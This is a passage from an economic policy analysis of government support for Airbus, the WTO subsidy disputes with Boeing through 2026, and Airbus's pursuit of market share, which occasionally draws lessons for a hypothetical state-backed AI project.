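Heather Hazard, commenting on Klepper's paper, questioned its model of competition, which implied that manufacturers would raise prices when demand was unexpectedly strong. In 1989 the three big manufacturers held orders worth an estimated $133 billion, yet their margins were thin. If competition was fiercer than Klepper assumed, he may have underestimated what customers gained from having another seller.

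Benkard (2004), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, used a later model in which firms choose when to enter and leave the market. The model could explain why so few firms make these aircraft and why they often sell them for less than the cost of building one more. Low prices are therefore not enough to show that a manufacturer depends on subsidies. On average, the market also produced only 10 per cent less total benefit than an ideal planner would have achieved. Governments therefore have fairly little room to improve on the market for the world as a whole, though one region could still gain at another's expense.

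### Politics inside the firm and the sale

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, airlines buy whichever aircraft is worth the price, but politics may have influenced some actual orders. In a paper for a 2020 workshop on the history of Airbus, Jopp and Spoerer found suggestive evidence that deliveries depended partly on who owned the airline and on its home country's trade, aid and former colonial ties with the United States or the Airbus countries.

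For their simulations, Baldwin and Krugman worked out Airbus's costs from its 1984 market share. If Airbus won some of those sales through political influence, its costs were probably more than 17.2 per cent above Boeing's.

Governments may also want something from a firm in return for supporting it. Seabright, who had worked on the 1995 model of Airbus, later wrote about this wider subject in *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms* (2011). There is some evidence from other industries that political ties affect employment. Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues used data on French plants in *The Cost of Political Connections* (2018) and found that chief executives with political connections changed their hiring to help regional politicians win re-election, and that the firms got no other benefits that made up for the cost. Desai and Olofsgård report in *The Costs of Political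 Influence* (2011) that favoured firms in developing countries enjoy better business conditions but give up some of their freedom to dismiss workers.

These studies were not about Airbus, but its partner states did bargain over work share, and Ziegler had used the threat of job losses to keep French funding. Some of Airbus's extra cost may have come from dividing the work to suit governments. Klepper attributes the extra cost to a late start, which would produce the same gap, and the simulations can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference would matter to a new venture because experience eventually makes up for a late start, while an inefficient division of work can last as long as the partnership.

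### Competing with a firm that need not make a profit

Economists first became interested in this industry because a government might be able to shift profits from a foreign firm to its own. Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing revisited*, call airliners a textbook example of such an industry. But in the main case of Baldwin and Krugman's model, Boeing loses $5.3 billion, Airbus still doesn't earn a normal return, and customers around the world gain $5.5 billion. Europe's subsidy mainly lowered aircraft prices for airlines, many of them American.

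Airbus could have this effect because its governments did not insist on a normal return. A private firm facing the same losses would probably have stayed out. Government support also protected Airbus from a price war. An established firm may cut its prices until a newcomer runs out of money, but Klepper points out that this makes no sense if governments have credibly promised to keep the newcomer in business. Boeing therefore had to plan on Airbus staying in the market.

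Baldwin and Krugman report that Boeing and McDonnell Douglas decided to bring out a more advanced aircraft a few years later instead of challenging the A320 directly. The firms remained rivals even though Airbus didn't need to make a profit, and some of their competition may have shifted to technology.

The same could happen with a joint AI project. If its partner states did not require a profit, it could charge less than private developers and survive losses that would force a private developer to close. Customers would benefit, but the private developers would earn less and have to work harder to stay ahead. The company that Tan and colleagues propose would probably put this kind of pressure on the makers of the leading models. A project that served needs the private developers had ignored would put less pressure on them. The A300, for example, had no close competitor when it first went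 on sale, and Baldwin and Krugman thought even the United States gained from it in those years.

In Klepper's model, the effect of government support also depends on its form. Money for development brings Airbus into the market but does not change how many aircraft it then builds, while a subsidy on each sale does change the number. When Daimler-Benz took over the German part of Airbus in 1989, the German government agreed to protect the company against a fall in the dollar, the currency in which airlines pay for aircraft. Klepper thought this could become a large subsidy on production.

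He simulated a subsidy of 20 per cent of the price on Airbus's narrow-body and long-range aircraft. Airbus's share of narrow-body sales rises from 31 to 60 per cent, but the number of aircraft sold by both firms rises by only 6.6 per cent, because Airbus takes most of its extra sales from Boeing. Prices hardly fall, so a government that pays for market share may do very little for customers. Net of the subsidy's cost, European customers' total benefit from buying aircraft drops from $33 billion to $5.5 billion.

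A sales subsidy may also provoke a rival government to respond with its own. In one of Klepper's simulations, Europe spends $14 billion on subsidising Airbus's sales. The United States can then restore Boeing's output with a 3 per cent subsidy costing about $4 billion, because Boeing's greater experience already gives it lower costs. Klepper concluded that the threat of such a response should deter Europe from trying to win market share through subsidies.

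## The trade dispute record

On 6 October 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about European support for Airbus. It named the European Community and the four governments that provided launch aid: France, Germany, Spain and Britain. ASIL's *The WTO EC – Aircraft Panel and Appellate Body Reports*, a note for international lawyers, reports more than 300 alleged subsidies over almost forty years. The EU complained about American support for Boeing the same day. The two cases, known as DS316 and DS353, lasted 17 years.

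British ministers had told Parliament that the terms of launch aid were commercially confidential. In DS316, the governments had to show their contracts, sales forecasts and appraisals to a panel of trade experts and to opposing lawyers, under special secrecy rules. The public version of the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2019), for example, has asterisks in place of confidential business information. Outsiders can read the panels' conclusions about the loans, but they often can't check the numbers.

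### What the United States had to prove

WTO rules define a subsidy as a financial contribution from a government that gives the recipient a benefit. A country challenging a subsidy must show that it is specific to certain firms or industries and that it harms the country's interests, for example by taking sales from its firms. The rules ban a few kinds of subsidy, including those that depend on exports, without requiring the challenger to prove harm.

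Launch aid was clearly a financial contribution, because governments handed over money. It was harder to settle whether the aid gave Airbus a benefit. A loan gives a benefit only if it costs the borrower less than a comparable commercial loan. Airbus stresses in its own account of the case that the WTO found the loans were subsidies only if their interest rates were below the market's. It leaves out that the panel found this to be true of every launch aid contract the Americans had challenged.

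These rules cover trade in goods. A joint AI project that sold access to its models over the internet would probably be selling a service, and the WTO has no comparable rules on subsidies for services. A rival's government might then impose tariffs or other restrictions without first proving harm.

### Finding a market rate

Commercial lenders did not normally offer unsecured loans that a manufacturer could leave unpaid if its aircraft failed. The panels therefore had to construct a market rate from two parts:

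market rate = corporate borrowing rate + project risk premium

The corporate borrowing rate is what investors charge the company for ordinary debt. The project risk premium is the extra return a lender would want if repayment depended on the sales of one aircraft. The panels added the two and compared the total with the return the government would earn if the aircraft sold as forecast.

The launch aid example from earlier shows how this works. The government advanced 100 and expected to receive 16 a year in years 6 to 20, a return of about 7.35 per cent. Suppose, again for illustration only, that the manufacturer could borrow normally at 5 per cent. If m is the market rate, a commercial lender would have advanced only as much as the expected payments were worth at that rate, and the rest of the 100 is the benefit:

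benefit = 100 − Σ 16 ÷ (1 + m)^t, for t = 6 to 20

| Project risk premium (percentage points) | Market rate | Value of expected payments | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 104 | None |
| 3 | 8% | 93 | 7 |
| 5 | 10% | 76 | 24 |
| 7 | 12% | 62 | 38 |

The same contract could be a fair commercial loan or a gift of more than a third of the money, depending on a premium that nobody could observe directly. At a market rate of 10 per cent, the government would have needed to charge a levy of about 0.53 per aircraft instead of 0.40.

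The two sides argued over the premium for years. USTR relied on the Ellis Report, a consultant's study that concluded launch aid was much cheaper than commercial loans with similar terms. When the dispute reached the A350, a long-range aircraft that Airbus developed after the A380, the EU objected on appeal that the panel had not based the premium on the A350's own risks. The WTO report on that appeal shows that the two sides also disagreed about the corporate borrowing rate, including whether the panel should have used the six-month average yield on a bond issued by EADS, Airbus's parent company.

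That bond may have made the market rate look too low. USTR pointed out that Moody's considered the continued availability of launch aid when it rated EADS's debt. If investors accepted a lower rate from EADS because they expected governments to share its losses, the market rate already reflected some government help.

### The panel of 2010

The panel reported on 30 June 2010. According to Third World Network's account of a later stage of the case, the panel found that launch aid for Airbus models from the A300 to the A380 had harmed American interests. It reached the same conclusion about capital that the French and German governments had put into Aerospatiale and Deutsche Airbus, and about some of the infrastructure they had provided.

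*Panel Report Answers to the WTO Dispute's Key Questions About Airbus Subsidies* (2010), a selection of extracts that seems to come from the American side, quotes the panel's description of launch aid as "a risk transferring device which significantly alters the economics" of a decision to launch an aircraft. The panel reasoned that without launch aid, Airbus could not have launched the same aircraft at the same times, and Boeing would have won some of the orders that went to Airbus. Economists had tried to answer much the same question by simulating a market without Airbus. The panel had better evidence about the contracts, but it also had to imagine what would have happened without the aid.

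USTR had claimed much larger effects. It said the American share of aircraft deliveries had fallen by nearly 20 percentage points in five years and the industry's revenue by 35 per cent. Those years included the slump in air travel after the attacks of September 2001, which would have reduced Boeing's revenue with or without Airbus. The loss of market share is harder to explain by the slump, although airlines may have preferred some of Airbus's aircraft.

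The panel also rejected part of the American case. USTR had challenged at least 11 loans, totaling about €1.6 billion, from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm. The panel did not accept that these loans were specific to Airbus, since the bank lends to firms in many industries.

### Exports and the A380

The United States also argued that the governments had tied their A380 loans to exports, which would have made the loans illegal even if they did no harm. Airbus had forecast total European demand for 247 aircraft with more than 400 seats. All four governments' contracts assumed that Airbus would sell substantially more A380s than this, so the governments must have expected exports. Airbus eventually delivered 251 A380s worldwide, four more than its forecast of European demand for all aircraft of that size.

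The panel accepted the argument that the German, Spanish and British loans were prohibited, but not that the French one was. Airbus is wrong to say that the panel, as well as the Appellate Body (the WTO's appeal court), found the loans "not prohibited".

The Appellate Body reversed the finding in May 2011. It held that a government can expect exports without making its money depend on them. The test was whether the subsidy encouraged a firm to export more than it would have done in response to demand at home and abroad. In the Appellate Body's example, a firm exports two units for every three it sells at home, and a subsidy allows it to make five more. The subsidy is tied to exports if the government expects the firm to export three or more of the five, while an expectation of two or fewer suggests that it is not. The Appellate Body did not have enough undisputed facts to apply this test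 to the A380.

On this reasoning, a government may make a loan that it can recover only if the firm exports a lot, as long as the loan doesn't encourage the firm to export rather than sell at home. A levy could therefore be allowed even when the home market is so small that most sales have to be abroad.

*The WTO Panel Report on Boeing Subsidies*, a 2011 article in the economics journal Intereconomics, notes that the Appellate Body reversed many of the panel's findings against the EU but upheld the main ones, which were that launch aid had given Airbus a benefit and caused Boeing to lose sales. The EU had to withdraw the subsidies or remove their harmful effects.

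### The ruling of 2018 and the tariffs of 2019

The EU said in December 2011 that it had complied. The United States disagreed, and another round of litigation lasted until May 2018. The Appellate Body then found that the EU had nothing more to do about the loans for the A300, A310, A320, A330 and A340. Airbus presents this as compliance, but it was largely because the subsidies had already expired, and a government can't withdraw an expired subsidy. The loans for the A380 and A350 still broke the rules.

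In October 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The United States had asked for about $10 billion. The award was an estimate of the yearly harm to American aircraft sales, not of the size of the subsidies. The United States imposed tariffs of 10 per cent on aircraft and 25 per cent on a range of other products, so exporters with no connection to Airbus bore part of the cost of the dispute.

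In December 2019 another panel considered the EU's latest attempts to comply. By Airbus's account, it found that the A380 loans no longer caused Boeing to lose sales because Airbus had stopped marketing the aircraft, so the A380's commercial failure had helped the EU's legal case. The panel also found that changes to the A350 loans had not brought them fully into line with the market. The EU appealed, but nobody could hear the appeal because the United States was blocking the appointment of new appeal judges.

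### American support for Boeing

The EU's own case alleged $23 billion in subsidies to Boeing. In 2011 a panel found that Boeing's airliner business had received at least $5.3 billion. Much of this was research support from NASA and the Department of Defense, and the rest included state and federal tax breaks. The panel concluded that without the research subsidies, Boeing could not have launched an aircraft with all the technologies of the 787. Airbus quotes this conclusion but summarises it more strongly, as a finding that Boeing could not have launched the 787 at all.

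The Appellate Body broadly confirmed the findings in 2012. The next year, after Boeing threatened to build elsewhere, Washington State gave it a new package of tax breaks that Airbus values at $8.7 billion. Governor Jay Inslee compared the pressure to having a gun put to one's ribs, with 20,000 jobs at stake. Although privately owned, Boeing used jobs to bargain for public money, and its threat was similar to the one Ziegler had used to keep French money for Airbus in the late 1960s.

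In 2019 the Appellate Body ruled against the United States again. Washington State repealed one of the tax breaks in March 2020, and the American government said this was enough to comply. Airbus called it only a first step. That October the WTO allowed the EU to impose tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year.

DS353 weakens the assumption, common in economic models of Airbus's entry, that Boeing competed without subsidies. But the support put different pressures on the two firms. Airbus owed a levy on each aircraft it delivered, while Boeing did not have to repay its research grants and tax breaks out of sales. Boeing's support therefore gave the American government no direct financial interest in how many 787s Boeing sold, although the government had many other reasons to want Boeing to do well.

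### Jospin and the battle against Boeing

The WTO judges a subsidy mainly by its terms and effects, and gives little weight to a government's motive. Even on exports, the Appellate Body wanted objective evidence of how a subsidy was likely to work, and would not rely on ministers' private hopes. USTR still wrote a good deal about motive. It quoted the French Prime Minister, Lionel Jospin, who told the French parliament in March 2000 that the aid was meant to "give Airbus the means to win the battle against Boeing".

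This is the clearest statement in the American submission that a government wanted Airbus to beat its rival. Jospin made it more than four years before the dispute began, so he wasn't trying to influence a trade panel. At the time, the governments were discussing launch aid for the A380 with Airbus, and his was one of the lenders.

But USTR chose the quotation to help win its case, and gave only one translated phrase, without the argument around it. It then used the phrase to explain why all four governments provided launch aid. What a French prime minister said in 2000 is poor evidence of why Britain lent money for the A320 in the 1980s, when the British Treasury wanted the manufacturer to pay. Politicians asking for money also tend to choose reasons they expect their audience to like. The speech is good evidence that Jospin thought beating Boeing would appeal to the French parliament, but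 weaker evidence that he would have refused the money without that aim.

Other quotations in the same submission point to different motives. Tony Blair praised the A380 as a product of co-operation between the four countries, and Jacques Chirac called it a success for European industrial policy. In November 2006 Dominique de Villepin, then the French Prime Minister, said the state's role in EADS was to defend a long-term vision that would guarantee jobs. USTR used these statements to show that the governments were running a single co-ordinated programme. They also suggest that ministers wanted jobs and co-operation as well as victories over Boeing, and could pursue these aims together.

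Airbus uses the same tactic in its own account, saying that Washington State openly designed its 2003 tax breaks to help "Boeing to beat Airbus". Each side could find officials on the other side who talked about winning, which suggests that wanting to beat a rival is not unique to joint ventures between states.

### The A350 contracts and the truce of 2021

In July 2020 Airbus agreed to change the French and Spanish loans for the A350, which it called the last contentious point. It said the contracts would now use the interest rate and risk assessment the WTO considered appropriate. In effect, Airbus offered to pay more on loans it had already received. It did not give the new rates in its statement.

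A late change like this can be expensive. In the launch aid example, suppose the government decides after six years of deliveries that it should have earned 10 per cent over the whole contract. The levy on each remaining aircraft would have to rise from 0.40 to about 0.70 to make up for the low payments on earlier ones. If the government corrected the rate only for the future, it would ask for less, but the manufacturer would keep most of the earlier benefit. The WTO never gave a final ruling on whether the new terms were enough, because there was no Appellate Body to hear the EU's appeal.

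The United States reached a truce with the EU on 15 June 2021 and with Britain two days later. USTR's *Suspension of Action* (2021) suspended the American tariffs for five years from July, and the EU and Britain suspended theirs. Under the truce, the United States and the EU promised that any finance for developing or producing large airliners would be on market terms, according to AFP's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (Naharnet, 2026). They also set up a working group and agreed to act together against what the USTR announcement called China's "non-market practices". China was developing its own airliners, and the possibility of a third competitor had given both sides a reason to suspend their dispute.

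Under the promise of market terms, governments could still lend to Airbus, but the two sides would have to agree on what a commercial lender would have charged. That question was the hardest part of the legal test, and the promise did not provide a court to decide it.

### After the five years

The truce has outlasted its planned five years. On 6 July 2026 the European Commission (2026) adopted a regulation that keeps the EU's tariffs suspended from 11 July, with no end date. According to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026), the Commission's stated reasons were that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs and that the circumstances had not changed. The Commission kept the right to review the decision. Britain's *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) announced that its arrangement with the United States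 would also continue.

A Reuters report in GDN Online described the truce as "extended indefinitely". That is accurate for the European tariffs, but it makes the arrangement sound more secure than it is. Neither side has given up the tariffs the WTO authorised, and either could try to bring them back.

On 29 June 2026, four days after the EU backed the extension, the EIB announced that it would lend Airbus €3 billion, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. Boeing asked the US government to demand a full account of the terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his office still had no details of the loan and warned that it might break the 2021 agreement.

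The EU replied that the money was for a broad research programme in civil aviation, defence and security, not launch aid for a particular aircraft. In iG's *O que está por trás do acirramento da disputa* (2026), a Commission spokesperson added that Airbus had to repay the loan in full, with interest. If so, Airbus would owe the money even if it never sold another aircraft, whereas launch aid was so valuable mainly because repayment depended on sales. The spokesperson also said that the bank made such loans every year to firms in many industries.

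That last point helped the EU in the original case, where the United States had to show that the EIB's loans were specific to Airbus. It is less useful now because the truce requires market terms. A common type of loan can still have a below-market interest rate, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether this one does without knowing the rate.

Inu Manak, a trade expert at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Deutsche Welle in November that the United States had so far only expressed its displeasure. The argument was still unresolved when Deutsche Welle published *Could the Airbus €3 billion loan row reignite a US-EU trade dispute?* (2026) on 1 December.

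The United States could also impose aircraft tariffs without going back to the WTO case. In July 2026 President Trump received a report on whether aircraft imports threatened national security. He chose not to impose tariffs at that point and allowed 180 days for negotiations, according to Travel Extra's *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs*. That period ends in early January 2027.

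## Airbus's pursuit of market share

The United States challenged launch aid at the WTO in October 2004, the year after Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. In the 1980s Airbus was still a distant third, behind Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, according to Informa Markets (2021). Airbus's managers set out to catch Boeing, but its market share also depended on Boeing's decisions.

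### Orders and deliveries

The table compares Airbus with Boeing alone. Orders are net, meaning new orders minus cancellations.

| Year | Orders: Airbus / Boeing | Airbus share | Deliveries: Airbus / Boeing | Airbus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 16 / 117 | 12% | 8 / 170 | 4% |
| 1980 | 47 / 374 | 11% | 39 / 299 | 12% |
| 1985 | 92 / 412 | 18% | 42 / 203 | 17% |
| 1990 | 404 / 456 | 47% | 95 / 385 | 20% |
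| 1994 (first lead in orders) | 125 / 112 | 53% | 123 / 272 | 31% |
| 1995 | 106 / 379 | 22% | 124 / 207 | 37% |
| 2000 | 520 / 588 | 47% | 311 / 483 | 39% |
| 2003 (first lead in deliveries) | 284 / 239 | 54% | 305 / 281 | 52% |
| 2010 | 574 / 530 | 52% | 510 / 462 | 52% |
| 2018 | 747 / 893 | 46% | 800 / 806 | 50% |
| 2025 | 889 / 1,173 | 43% | 793 / 600 | 57% |

Airbus's early shares look too high in this table because it leaves out McDonnell Douglas until Boeing took it over in 1997. The definition of the market affects the shares even more. The National Academies put Airbus's share of orders in 1980 at 49 per cent, apparently counting only wide-body aircraft, but its share of all Airbus and Boeing orders that year was 11 per cent.

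Airbus first passed Boeing on orders in 1994, which FlightGlobal called arguably the worst year on record for orders. Boeing then raised production and cut its prices, and Airbus's share of orders collapsed in 1995.

Deliveries follow orders by a few years, so each firm could cite the measure that suited it. In 2001 a Boeing sales executive asked how Airbus could talk of 50 per cent when Boeing had 61 per cent of deliveries. HeraldNet's *Airbus' war of words* reports that John Leahy, Airbus's sales chief, replied that orders become deliveries in two to three years. Airbus took the lead in deliveries two years later, which proved him right.

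Airbus also bought some of its present market share. In 2018 it took control of a smaller airliner from the Canadian firm Bombardier and renamed it the A220. Without the 93 A220s it delivered in 2025, Airbus would have had 54 per cent of that year's deliveries instead of 57.

In 2025 Boeing won more net orders than Airbus for the first time in seven years. Boeing (2026) put its total at 1,173, while a Reuters report quoted in AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026) gave 1,075. Both figures exceed Airbus's 889. Airbus was ahead again in the first ten months of 2026, with 1,305 net orders to Boeing's 783.

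Orders now have little effect on how many aircraft Airbus delivers in the short run. Airbus had 8,754 aircraft on order at the end of 2025 (Airbus, 2026), which would take 11 years to build at that year's rate. Its share of deliveries depends mainly on how fast it and Boeing can build aircraft.

### Who chose the 50 per cent target

Airbus's founders aimed for 30 per cent of the market. On the best evidence, the later target of 50 per cent dates from 1995. Leahy (2016) recalled that Airbus had only 18 per cent that year, "when we set the target to reach 50% by 2000". Informa Markets says Leahy came up with the target himself. He had become sales chief in 1994, under Jean Pierson, who had run Airbus since 1985.

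Both accounts appeared more than 20 years later, and one is by the man who gets the credit, but reports from the 1990s support them. By December 1996 Airbus was saying publicly that it would raise its market share from 31 per cent to 50 per cent by 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Revving Its Engines for Challenge*. In 1998 Pierson again said he wanted an even split with Boeing, according to the aviation journalist Mike Martin.

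None of these accounts mentions a government or member firm asking for the target. In the mid-1990s, the members spent more than two years studying a very large airliner with Boeing. Pierson complained that this had cost Airbus at least a year, according to The Independent's *Airbus boss slams owners*. The joint study would have been odd if the members were pressing him to beat Boeing. They must at least have accepted the target, since they had to build the extra aircraft, and the supervisory board's minutes might show that they had a larger role.

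The target of half the market most likely came from Airbus's managers, although governments later found it useful. Airbus had held the target for about five years when Lionel Jospin told the French parliament in 2000 about winning the battle against Boeing. Even if partner states left market share out of the founding agreement of a joint AI project, the project's managers could still adopt a target of their own.

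In another report by Martin, Leahy said Airbus did not want 75 or 80 per cent of the market and did not intend to put Boeing out of business. He also argued that two rivals can earn more by settling into a balance than by fighting for dominance. Airbus had reason to think so, because the price war that began in 1995 hurt both firms' profits even during a boom.

Noël Forgeard, who succeeded Pierson in 1998, was sceptical about chasing market share. "A market share cannot, in itself, summarise a business strategy," he told Max Kingsley-Jones, another aviation journalist, and he promised to concentrate on value for shareholders and customers. But two years later Leahy had raised the goal to between 50 and 55 per cent. Guy Norris reported that Airbus had just taken 55 per cent of the orders for 1999 by number and 52 per cent by value.

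### From consortium to listed company

Forgeard was talking about shareholder value while Airbus was still a GIE with no ordinary shareholders. In 1996 analysts expected Airbus to earn about $500 million on revenue of $10 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported. Some of them suspected that this profit hid heavy losses by the members on the parts they made.

Günter Rexrodt, the German economics minister, wanted Airbus to be a single company responsible for its own production, costs and results. The members had already agreed to plan for a private company by the end of 1999, but in December 1996 they could not agree on how to create it. Aerospatiale was the most reluctant. Its president pointed out that Airbus had won 30 per cent of the world market in 25 years under the existing system. Aerospatiale also stood to lose a good deal of control, because British Aerospace and the German partner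 were interested in merging and together held 57.9 per cent of Airbus.

EADS, the merged French, German and Spanish group, began operating as a listed company on 10 July 2000, according to Airbus' *Our Product History*. In 2001 EADS and BAE Systems transferred their Airbus factories to a new company, Airbus SAS, in exchange for shares in it.

Under the GIE, a member gained by charging a high price for its own part of the aircraft, even if that made the aircraft less profitable for the others. Once a single company owned the factories, a saving in Hamburg was worth as much to a French shareholder as to a German one. Investors could also see the company's results and sell their shares if they were dissatisfied.

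The new company owed levies on its launch aid, so it was still expected to repay that aid as well as make profits and pay dividends. For 2024 Airbus paid its shareholders a dividend of €2 a share and a special dividend of €1 a share.

The governments stayed involved. The French state and the media group Lagardère held about 30 per cent of EADS through a joint holding company, Germany's DaimlerChrysler held about the same, and the Spanish state had a smaller stake. A pact among these shareholders gave them control over the board and important decisions. Until 2007 EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each role. By contrast, Britain's BAE Systems sold its 20 per cent of Airbus to EADS in October 2006, and the British government remained a lender with no stake in the company.

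The pact ended after EADS tried to merge with BAE Systems in 2012. The British, French and German governments could not agree on terms, and the firms abandoned the merger that October. In December the main shareholders agreed to a reform, which a shareholders' meeting approved in March 2013. France and Germany could each hold up to about 12 per cent of the shares and Spain about 4 per cent, with a combined limit of 28 per cent. The three states gave up their powers to appoint directors and block strategic decisions, although France and Germany kept special rights over sensitive defence work.

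France now owns 10.9 per cent of Airbus, Germany 10.8 per cent and Spain 4.1 per cent. Their combined share of the €4.96 billion that Airbus earned in 2025 is about €1.3 billion, though Airbus pays out only part of its earnings as dividends. The three states want Airbus to make a profit because they are shareholders, but as providers of launch aid they also gain from each delivery, whether or not the aircraft makes money.

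### Why Airbus built the A380

Launching the A380 was the largest decision Airbus made while it was changing from a consortium into a company. Airbus had studied a very large airliner since 1988 and in 1996 set up a division to develop one. The 747 had no rival in that market and brought in about a third of Boeing's profit, according to industry sources quoted by the Los Angeles Times. A successful A380 would therefore earn money for Airbus and take away Boeing's best source of profit.

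Airbus managers also drew a lesson from McDonnell Douglas, whose market share had fallen to 5 per cent by late 1996. Philippe Jarry, an Airbus vice president, thought that a manufacturer without an aircraft in every part of the market could not survive. On this view, the A380 would help Airbus sell its smaller aircraft, so a forecast for the A380 alone would understate its value. This argument is hard to check, and it gave managers a reason to go ahead even if the forecast was doubtful.

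The forecasts were large and varied widely. In 1996 Pierson expected airlines to buy 800 very large aircraft over 20 years at about $200 million each. Later that year other Airbus executives predicted a market of at least 600 aircraft and total revenue of $280 billion. At Pierson's price, that revenue would have required sales of 1,400 aircraft.

By April 2000 Airbus expected airlines to need 1,200 aircraft of 400 seats or more by 2018 and was confident of winning half of those orders, Aviation Strategy reported. Boeing forecast 900 and thought airlines would increasingly fly smaller aircraft directly between cities instead of collecting passengers at a few large airports. In 1987, for example, an American airline offered just one flight a day from Chicago to Europe, a 747 to London. By 2000 two American airlines were flying from Chicago to 11 European cities, using the smaller 767 and 777.

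| Basis | A380s by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Half of Airbus's forecast market | 600 |
| Half of Boeing's forecast market | 450 |
| Actual deliveries | 234 |

Even if Airbus had used Boeing's more cautious forecast, and still assumed that it would win half the market, it would have expected nearly twice as many sales as it achieved. Boeing was right about how airlines would use their aircraft but may have underestimated how far this would reduce demand for the largest ones.

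In 1996 Pierson hinted that Airbus could pay for the aircraft from its own cash and private finance. By 2000 Britain had promised £530 million, and Aviation Strategy expected France, Germany and Spain to lend another $3 billion. That would have brought the governments' share to about 31 per cent of the planned $12.5 billion, just below the limit in the 1992 agreement with the United States.

British ministers were privately unhappy about lending to a company as profitable as BAE Systems, but they liked the prospect of 22,000 jobs, and BAE threatened to build the wings in Italy or Canada. Jobs therefore gave the British government a reason to fund the aircraft that was separate from the managers' aim of competing with the 747.

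### Wiring and jobs

Airbus divided the work among its existing factories. Workers in Wales built the wings, Hamburg and Saint-Nazaire supplied large parts of the fuselage, and Spanish factories made much of the tail. Ships, barges and road convoys took the sections to Toulouse for assembly. The aircraft then flew to Hamburg, where workers fitted the cabins.

Each A380 contained more than 500 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software, and when the fuselage sections reached Toulouse, much of the wiring from Hamburg didn't fit and workers had to redo it by hand. The old division between national firms was probably partly to blame, since each had chosen its own tools. But Boeing had serious delays with the 787 soon afterwards, so having a single private owner does not guarantee that an aircraft's parts will fit together.

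In June 2006 Airbus announced a second long delay, and EADS shares fell 26 per cent in a day. Forgeard, by then joint chief executive of EADS, resigned in July along with the head of Airbus. In October EADS added another year to the delay and said the problems would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010. The number of aircraft Airbus needed to sell to break even rose from about 270 to 420. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007, nearly two years late.

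To save money, Airbus proposed to cut 10,000 jobs and sell several factories. It postponed the announcement in February 2007 because the French and German sides could not agree on who would build which parts of its next aircraft, the A350. German Chancellor Angela Merkel and French President Jacques Chirac discussed the plan, and both wanted the cuts to be fair to their countries. The final plan cut 4,300 jobs in France, 3,700 in Germany, 1,600 in Britain and 400 in Spain. Workers in several countries went on strike or demonstrated.

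These cuts were close to the shares the national firms had held in the GIE. The similarity may only reflect where Airbus's employees worked, but the argument over the A350 suggests that work share still mattered six years after the merger. Investors could now demand savings, but governments still argued about where the company would make them.

### The end of the A380

Emirates, the Dubai airline, bought 123 of the 251 A380s that Airbus delivered. Other airlines lost interest as engine makers produced more efficient engines for smaller twin-engined aircraft. Leahy put off his retirement to secure another Emirates order, which came in early 2018, according to AirlineRatings' *Airbus supersalesman blames engines for A380 failure*. By then Airbus was building 12 A380s a year, down from 30 in 2014.

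In February 2019 Emirates cut its A380 order by 39 aircraft and chose smaller Airbus models instead. Airbus announced the same day that it would stop making the A380, and it delivered the last one in December 2021, with part of its launch aid still unpaid. Airbus could stop without asking a government for permission, and its shareholders would have borne much of the cost of building aircraft that nobody wanted. Britain and France, by contrast, were bound by a treaty that made it risky for either to withdraw on its own, and they finished 16 Concordes after their own officials had reported that the market was gone.

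Airbus kept the A380 production line open for some years by relying on one customer's orders. Boeing offered a much cheaper alternative, a longer version of the 747 called the 747-8, but sold only about 155, so neither company gained much from competing to sell the largest airliners.

### The A320neo and the 737 MAX

Competition for smaller aircraft mattered far more. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an A320 with new engines that cut fuel consumption by about 15 per cent. According to Hepher's *The man who sold the sky*, Leahy hoped it would win over airlines that flew Boeing's 737, but he had to persuade reluctant Airbus bosses to approve it. The neo cost much less to develop than an entirely new aircraft, and airlines ordered more than 1,200 in 2011.

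Boeing had expected airlines to wait for an all-new replacement for the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought from Boeing for years, ordered 460 single-aisle jets, 260 from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a lobby group, traces the order to Leahy's decision to go after the largest American airlines. Of the Boeing jets, 100 were to be 737s with new engines, a version that Boeing's board had not yet approved. The board approved it in August, and it became the 737 MAX.

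Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Regulators grounded the model worldwide, and the United States did not allow it to fly again until November 2020.

An investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Managers had a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million an aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to play down anything new about how the aircraft flew. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at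 the factory, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and its leading Republicans did not endorse it. But the report drew on internal Boeing documents and interviews, and named several causes besides competition, including poor design assumptions, Boeing's concealment of information and weak supervision by the regulator.

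Airbus's success explains why Boeing was in a hurry, but not why Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor or told pilots so little about it. Boeing's managers chose how to respond to the pressure from Airbus. They could have accepted a later date, paid for more training or designed the software differently, and any of these would have cost Boeing far less than the crashes did.

The grounding of the 737 MAX then helped Airbus gain share. In 2019 Airbus delivered 863 aircraft and Boeing delivered 380, and Boeing's cancellations exceeded its new orders. Airbus could not take full advantage because its production slots were full for years ahead and airlines that switched would have had to retrain their crews. In October 2025 the A320 family passed the 737 as the most-delivered jet airliner.

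### The next single-aisle aircraft

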